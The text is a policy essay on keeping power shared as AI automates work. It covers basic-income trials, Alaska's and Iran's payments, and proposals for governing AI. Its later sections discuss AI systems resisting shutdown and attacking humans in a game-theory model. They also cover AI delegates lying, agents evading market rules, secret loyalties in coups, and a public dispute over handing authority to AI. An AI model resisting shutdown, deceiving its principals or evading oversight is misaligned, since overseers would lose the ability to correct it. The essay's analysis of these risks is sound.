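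Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services and most of their free time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and although more of them wanted to start a business, few did. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year, then fell back to the level of the control group.

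Critics can fairly call this a modest return on $36,000 per person. But if AI did most of the work, it would hardly matter that people worked two hours less. The wellbeing result is more troubling for anyone who expects cash payments to make up for losing a job. That result may only mean that people get used to a higher income, or that these recipients knew their payments would end in 2023.

Payments had less effect on work in other American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those trials paid 500 or more people, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than that average.

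The OpenResearch trial also tested whether money makes poorer people more politically active. Richer Americans vote more, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that an extra $1,000 a month had no effect on political participation and changed political preferences little. In *New Research*, Miller reports some signs that recipients came to value work more. But the money was a private gift that no politician could take away, so recipients had no reason to organise in its defence. People who depended on a government for their income might behave differently.

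The gap in employment narrowed towards the end of the trial, perhaps because recipients were preparing for the payments to stop. After the trial, the gap was no longer statistically significant. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, sets out a plan to compare the two groups until March 2026, which should show whether any of the effects last.

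### A 12-year promise in Kenya

A trial in rural Kenya comes closer to testing the effect of a lasting promise of cash. In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in some villages. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups.

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
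| 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500 near the start |
| 100 | Nothing |

The researchers surveyed the villages after nearly two years, when adults in the three paid groups had received about the same total. The 12-year and two-year groups had also received it in the same instalments, and differed only in the payments they expected next.

In the villages with the 12-year promise, the number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter compared with the unpaid villages. Business profits rose by about half. People did not work less overall, but many moved from farm work for wages to working for themselves. They ate more protein and reported much less depression.

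The two-year payments led to fewer new businesses than the 12-year payments. Someone who expects ten more years of income can save up for a shop and be confident of stocking it, and people in the 12-year villages were far more likely to join savings clubs. So the same money seems to have done more good when people believed it would continue. This conclusion is tentative because the differences between the two groups were borderline statistically significant. Two of the five researchers are also unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

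The single payment of $500 helped businesses at least as much as the promise of 12 years of payments, but it did less for mental health. That is one reason to give people shares at the start instead of an income, at least where they lack money to invest but have something to invest in.

A 2025 working paper, reported by TIME (2026), found that infant deaths fell by 48 per cent in Kenyan households that received GiveDirectly's cash. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early findings that recipients of one-off payments in Kenya still spent about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. In Uganda, the gains from a different set of grants had largely faded after nine years, but they reappeared during the pandemic, when men who had received a grant were better able to keep their jobs and income.

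The 12-year payments should end in about 2030, and until then they depend on a charity, GiveDirectly, and its donors. GiveDirectly says in *Sending monthly payments to people living in extreme poverty in Africa* that its basic income payments have risen with inflation to about $40 a month, but that statement covers its programmes in three countries, not this trial in particular. The villagers have no vote on what GiveDirectly does and no obvious way to force it to continue the payments.

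### Alaska pays everyone

Alaskans have received a dividend for more than 40 years. In the 1970s oil brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has been able to claim an equal share of some of the fund's earnings each year.

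The dividend is hard to study because almost all Alaskans receive it. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska in the decades after 1982 with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before then. Employment was no lower in Alaska, but the share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17 per cent.

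Jones and Marinescu think two effects of Alaska's dividend on employment roughly cancelled out. Some people work less when they have more money, and studies of lottery winners suggest that this should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. Other research suggests that this would raise employment by about one point.

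The OpenResearch trial could not have detected the second effect, because its recipients were scattered across 19 counties. It also paid $12,000 a year, while Alaska's dividend has never been more than about $3,300. Jones and Marinescu's result is therefore reassuring about small payments to everyone, but less so about an income that people could live on. The result also depends on shops hiring people, so the extra spending would create far fewer jobs if machines did the serving and stocking.

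### From a formula to a yearly argument

Alaska's constitution lets the state invest the principal of its Permanent Fund, the money originally put in, but not spend it. The constitution does not guarantee a dividend. An ordinary state law sets the formula, under which about half of an average year's earnings should go to residents. Legislators followed it for more than three decades, and the dividend rose from a low of $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

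Then the price of oil collapsed and left the state with a deficit of billions of dollars. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the legislature had to approve the money every year and that the governor could veto it, regardless of the formula.

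Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full dividends. The legislature has not paid the full formula amount since. In 2026, proposals for the dividend ranged from $1,000 to almost $4,000.

| Stage in 2026 | Payment to each resident |
|---|---|
| Governor's budget | About $3,600 |
| House finance committee | About $3,800 |
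| Full House | About $1,500 |
| Senate | $1,000, plus $150 for energy costs |
| Final law | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the governor's figure would have used up about half of the state's savings, and that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senator Bert Stedman said schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people would rather have a school or a large cheque. KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026) explains that the governor can veto items in the budget but cannot add to them, so Walker could halve the dividend by himself but Dunleavy could not restore it. The final amount was $1,200, according to El Cronista's *Alaska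 sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

Alaska's Permanent Fund grew from $65.1 billion in September 2020 to $91.9 billion in mid-2026, while the dividend went from $992 to $1,000. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion over its last financial year, according to *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) from Alaska News, a site that drafts its articles with AI. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) puts the cost of a $1,500 dividend at roughly $1 billion, so a $1,000 dividend costs about $670 million, less than a fifth of what the fund sent the state.

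Residents still benefit from the rest, which pays for schools and other services in a state with no income tax and no statewide sales tax. The Senate's president, Gary Stevens, calls this a kind of dividend. But smaller dividends hurt poor people most. Losing $1,000 costs someone who earns $20,000 5% of their income, compared with 0.5% for someone who earns $200,000. An income tax could have raised the same sum mainly from people with higher incomes.

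Even the principal can lose value to inflation, because the constitution protects only its dollar amount. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for the second year in a row, the state moved none of the fund's earnings into the principal to offset inflation.

### Iran's shrinking payment

Inflation did much more damage in Iran. In December 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government cut the subsidies that had kept fuel, electricity and bread cheap. In exchange it paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for almost every person in the country. It had already put the first instalments into bank accounts, where people could see the money but not withdraw it until prices went up.

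Relative to incomes, this payment was far larger than Alaska's, worth more than a quarter of what a typical household earned. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei still found no evidence that it made people work less.

But the law did not tie the payment to prices. Inflation reached or exceeded 30 per cent in several of the following years, and by early 2022 the 455,000 rials bought about a tenth of what it once had. Sanctions caused much of the inflation. The scheme probably added to it, because the payments cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap.

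In 2014 Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, asked families who did not need the cash payment to give it up. About 73 million people applied to keep it, and only around 2.4 million declined. Openly cutting the payment would have angered nearly the whole country, but the government could keep the amount fixed while inflation reduced its real cost.

Iran's government offered new payments mainly when it was taking something else away. In November 2019 it announced payments for about 60 million people as it raised petrol prices overnight, and security forces killed hundreds of protesters. In 2022 it ended a subsidy on imported food and began paying most people 3 or 4 million rials a month. Both the payments and the killings fit Acemoglu's model of how rulers respond to the threat of revolt.

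### What made payments last

Alaska's constitutional rule has kept the principal from being spent. The rule doesn't cover the dividend, so a single veto ended 34 years of following the formula. The designers of an AI fund could write both the savings and the payment into the constitution, although that would make the payment harder to reduce in a real emergency. Sanders's bill would put neither in the constitution, leaving Congress with the same yearly choice that Alaska's legislators face.

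Having many recipients who vote protects a dividend less than one might expect. Over 600,000 Alaskans get the dividend, and they have probably stopped politicians from abolishing it. But the same people want good schools and no income tax, so a politician who cuts the dividend can offer them something in return. Voters are also more likely to notice a cut than a payment that stays the same while prices rise.

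An automatic formula solves the second problem if the government has to follow it. The United States has raised Social Security pensions in line with prices since 1975, and Congress has delayed an increase only once, by six months in 1983. This is a better record than Alaska's or Iran's. Tens of millions of pensioners would notice a missed increase, and workers expect to need the same protection later. But a tax on wages funds most of the programme, and its reserves are due to run out in the early 2030s. Benefits would then fall by about a fifth or more unless Congress acted. If AI shrank wages, the reserves would run out sooner.

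All these payments went to people in economies that still depended on human work. More than half of the OpenResearch participants had jobs when the trial began, and Iran's rulers needed people to work in the oilfields and the police. In Alaska, people have been leaving the state for a decade, and Representative Zack Fields argued during the 2026 budget debate for spending more on schools to persuade people to stay. A state would have less reason to care whether people left if machines did the work.

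## Proposals for keeping power shared

People can receive an annual dividend and still have no say in what companies and governments do with AI. Some proposals therefore share decision-making power instead of money. Sanders's commission would do this through shareholder votes, while other proposals rely on government purchasing, the design of AI systems, private bargaining or treaties.

In 1788, James Madison doubted that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, would restrain people who wanted more of it, and his doubt applies to all of these proposals. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies can adapt to transformative AI, borrows the phrase in *These Parchment Barriers*. He too thinks automation may soon end rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A written rule about AI would then protect people only if someone could still enforce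 it.

### A council chosen by lot

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council. Its 100 members would be chosen at random to represent the country and would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by AI developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures.

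Developers could ignore the council, but the federal government would buy only models trained on one of its three constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would check the drafts for gaps and dangers and assess the models trained on them. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions it inherited.

This would give the council more power than past citizens' panels on AI, whose sponsors could discard whatever they disliked. But its power would depend on how much developers wanted federal contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, including Anthropic. Even the full $200 million, received in one year, would be only about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate. Anthropic has also risked government business on principle by refusing to let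 the military use its models for autonomous weapons. Frazier expects large companies and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would make ignoring the standard more costly.

Companies might also try to capture the council. Random selection gives some protection, because members have no election campaigns for companies to fund. But a company could win over 51 people more easily than a majority of Congress, and it would have two years to do so. Industry experts would help write the briefing, and developers could submit their own constitutions. If the council picked the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already used, those companies could claim the public's approval without changing anything.

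Congress could reduce these risks by reserving one of the three places for a draft from the public, letting critics of the industry write part of the briefing, and barring members from working for AI companies afterwards. Protecting the council from the White House would be harder. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss, and the center would influence what members learned, which drafts looked safe and when the council met early.

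The council would also have little protection if people lost their bargaining power. Its members would have nothing of their own to withhold, and a government that no longer needed public support could abolish it or buy whatever models it liked.

### Rules that are too early or too slow

A constitution that the council chose in January could be out of date by summer. Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who also have to apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. He cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that it is hard to write rules for the future because lawmakers don't know what will happen or what they will want when it does. For example, a council in 2024 might have written careful rules on chatbots' political opinions but nothing about swarms of agents that break into other companies' systems.

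Frazier's proposal partly addresses this by letting CAISI recall the council and suggest amendments if new capabilities make a constitution inadequate. The council could also choose constitutions that state broad principles. These last longer than detailed instructions but leave more to interpretation, which in practice would fall to the company that trains the model.

In a February podcast interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow" (reported by Obsolete). The council would avoid that problem because Congress would have to set it up only once, and council members could then revise the rules themselves.

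Regular inspections could also save time. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company about every three months. The government would then know about a dangerous model before the company asked to release it. She suggested this partly because a model can leak, or the company can misuse it, before release.

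### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can stop a coup, but automated soldiers might not refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues want developers to build that refusal into AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal that AI agents should refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person or organisation they work for.

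The idea comes from the ordinary law on people who act for others. A bookkeeper who hides a client's income breaks the law even if the client told her to. If people could hire agents who had no such duty, they could profit from crimes while others suffered the harm. If a president who had lost an election ordered an automated police force to lock legislators out of their building, a law-following system would refuse, while one that simply obeyed its owner would do it.

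Elected legislatures wrote much of the law, which also gives it a better claim to govern AI than a company's own list of values. According to *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), O'Keefe argued for law-following AI as early as 2022, and the researcher John Nay has since proposed that developers align AI with "democratically endorsed law".

Customers probably won't insist on law-following AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that people once predicted society would reject autonomous agents until someone had a credible way to make them safe, and that this prediction was wrong. Some customers might even prefer an agent that would break the law for them. Governments would therefore have to require law-following AI, starting with their own police and armed forces, where disobedience matters most.

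Existing laws may not fit AI well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them faster or on a far larger scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to evade market manipulation rules written for human traders. Many crimes also require intent, and it is unclear whether an AI system can have it. To address this, a legislature could tell developers to treat an AI system's action as illegal if it would be a crime for a person with the same information.

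The law can also be unjust, or change. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many of its members under arrest or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. A law-following AI might have refused to help with some of the violence before the vote, but afterwards it could have treated Hitler's decrees as valid. It might also refuse to help people resist a dictatorship, since resistance is usually illegal. Developers could add limits that no new law could override, such as a ban on helping anyone cancel elections. Someone would have to choose those limits, and Frazier's council would be suited to the task.

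Law-following AI is an attempt to replace bargaining power that people may lose, but the replacement is fragile. An army contains thousands of people who each decide whether to obey, whereas a million copies of one model will probably all respond to an order in the same way. Whoever controls the model could also retrain it to stop refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who explain how AI-enabled coups might happen, recommend independent checks for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A government could also buy its military AI from several developers, so a plotter would have to corrupt more than one model. This would help less if the developers had trained their models on one another's output.

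### Delegates that bargain for citizens

Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes that AI agents represent people in negotiations. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many disputes by bargaining if their legal rights are clear and reaching a deal costs little. Large groups seldom bargain because organising them is too expensive. Krier thinks AI agents could make such bargaining cheap. The state would still set and enforce the basic rules.

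Suppose a noisy data centre disturbs 10,000 residents, and each would pay $300 for quiet nights. Quieter cooling equipment would cost $2 million. If the company has a legal right to make the noise, the residents could buy the equipment for $200 each and still gain. But if meetings and lawyers cost another $200 each, the deal is no longer worth making. AI delegates that could negotiate it for $1 per resident would make it worthwhile again.

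The residents would still have to pay, though. If the law gave them a right to quiet, the company would have to spend the $2 million itself. Delegates can help people make better use of their rights, but they can't give them rights they lack. This limit matters more if people can no longer strike, because their bargaining power would then depend almost entirely on rights that courts still enforced. Someone with no savings would also do badly in any system that measured her dislike of noise by what she could pay to stop it.

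Delegates would also have an incentive to lie. Each could save its owner $200 by claiming that she doesn't mind the noise and letting her neighbours pay. If enough delegates did this, nobody would get quiet nights. The residents could agree beforehand to be bound by a majority decision, but they would then be forming a small government, with the usual problems.

People would also need delegates loyal to them. *Superintelligence and Law* cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that calls for "agent advocates" instead of "platform agents". A platform agent works for the company that supplies it, and might accept a poor deal for a user if the company did business with the other side. Legislators could give the makers of delegates a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. Publicly funded delegates could help people who can't afford good ones.

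### Several governments together

Amodei has suggested that a group of democratic governments oversee AI. In the CBS interview in September, Jo Ling Kent asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, and he answered, "To the right combination of governments." When she asked whether he would hand over the company, he offered a weaker answer, "some kind of oversight". He said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

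A simple calculation supports his reason for wanting several. Suppose a government in sole control of a powerful AI system has a one in ten chance of wanting to abuse it. If seven such governments shared control, at least four had to agree before using it, and each went wrong independently, the chance of abuse would fall to about 0.3 per cent. The benefit would be smaller in reality, because democracies influence one another and a crisis could push several of them in the same direction at once.

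Governments often insist on a veto where their security is at stake. If each of the seven had a veto and a one in ten chance of wrongly blocking a useful project, at least one would block it 52 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, wrongful refusals would be as rare as abuse.

Governments have shared control of a dangerous industry before. In the 1950s, France, West Germany and four neighbours placed their coal and steel under a joint authority, partly so that none could secretly rearm. The authority was working just over two years after it was first proposed. Joint governance of AI might come too late for the dangers Amodei expects within months, so governments would need temporary powers in the meantime.

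The United States would be the hardest member to control, because many of the largest data centres are on its territory and it could seize them. But its partners could withhold chipmaking supplies, since a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. This bargaining power doesn't depend on ordinary people's work, so it could survive automation for some time. But it belongs to governments, and would help their citizens only as long as those governments remained democratic.

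Lovely's objection is that Amodei would not be fully subordinate to any government or group of governments. He asks readers to imagine that an entrepreneur had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The objection is reasonable, though no group of governments has yet offered to take charge.

### A state that is too powerful

Any government strong enough to control AI companies might use AI against its own people. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the Harvard Salient, a student journal, raises this objection to a lecture Ball gave at Harvard in October. According to the article, he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which could create a government-run monopoly. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared that a ban would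 drive development underground.

Governments have already shown how this power can grow without clear limits. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, though officials had no specific authority to block a release. The article argues that some public control was justified but calls the improvised approach "extremely sub-optimal". Axios reported in June that the government had no clear answer on who should decide such cases, what evidence they needed, or how the public would know that a decision was justified.

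The usual remedy is to divide authority among several bodies. One could write the rules, another could test models, and a court could hear appeals, but none of them would run an AI system itself. Frazier's council fits this approach because it would choose constitutions but could not operate models. However, dividing authority slows decisions, and a president could cite an emergency to bypass these bodies. Congress could let officials block a model immediately but make the order expire after 30 days unless a court or legislature renewed it.

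### AI systems as parties

All these proposals treat AI as something that people control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what would happen if AI systems had their own goals and could resist being shut down. They argue for giving such systems limited private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Their argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals strategically, not that they are conscious. The proposal does not include the right to vote.

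Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals they dislike, and the system can try to disempower them first. Each side would prefer peace to open conflict, but neither can trust the other. The numbers in this example are invented, and the humans' result comes first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
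| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans do better by attacking whatever the AI does. They get 4 instead of 2 if the AI is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1. This can change if the AI can own property and make contracts that courts will enforce. Humans could then pay it for its work, and it could buy computing power or whatever else its goals require. If trade adds 3 to each side's result from peace, both get 5 by keeping the peace, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4.

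Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If humans expect the AI to attack, they still do better by attacking (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for the AI. Each side would need a reason to trust the other, perhaps a long series of small contracts that both had honoured. Humans would also have a commitment problem, because a legislature could take the AI's rights away.

The argument also depends on humans having something worth buying. Even if AI were better at everything, a system with limited computing power could gain by leaving some work to people. But if computing power became very abundant, as in Restrepo's model, human work would add little to what AI could produce. If trade added only 1 to the AI's result, peace would be worth 3 to it, less than the 4 it would again get from attacking peaceful humans. Private-law rights might therefore keep the peace for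 a while, then fail for the same reason workers would lose their bargaining power.

Property rights might also allow AI systems that worked around the clock and spent little on themselves to own much of the economy, then use their wealth to influence politics without a vote. A legislature could tax or cap their holdings, but that would make Salib and Goldstein's bargain less attractive to AI systems. Developers could instead try to build systems that accept human control without being offered property rights in return. If they succeeded, the bargain would be unnecessary, so it is best seen as a precaution in case they failed.

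### The handover dispute

In November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed, without outside verification, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Wang called for an alternative to the industry's "default path". The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to.

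Three days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

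Mills also cited an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in February that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

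There is a serious argument for handing some decisions to AI. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers, insisting on human drivers would mean more deaths. Lovely, who opposes a general handover, accepts that it could become unethical to let human surgeons operate if robots were clearly better. But nearly everyone agrees on what a driver or surgeon should achieve, so accident and survival rates can show whether humans or machines do it better. People disagree about what a government should achieve, including how much growth to give up for greater equality, and they can't settle that with statistics.

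Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". In the statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on automating tasks. He wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, and thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses that threatened jobs.

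The distinction between governing and tasks is useful but becomes unclear inside government. Deciding one person's claim for disability benefit is a task. If AI decided every claim, chose which taxpayers to audit and recommended every prison sentence, it would do much of the governing, even if elected politicians still passed the laws. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei didn't say where to draw the line on self-improving AI, and that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

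Amodei also accused some rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Rivals have a commercial reason to make Anthropic look extreme. Sam Altman had said earlier in the month that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" was "a terrible sales pitch", but OpenAI also sells systems that automate more and more work.

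The public evidence that Amodei wants AI to govern is weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. The claim about Anthropic's employees is harder to judge because it rests on anonymous sources and an old slide. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected a handover.

Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could produce a handover even if every executive opposes one. Ball makes a similar argument in a lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*. He thinks owners will have a strong incentive to stop interfering once human managers only slow their companies down.

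Mowshowitz thinks AI companies have no stable plan for avoiding this, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor the rest. But his approach requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to report to the government on how much of their AI development they have automated. Officials could then see which decisions people had stopped making, in time to reverse the change.
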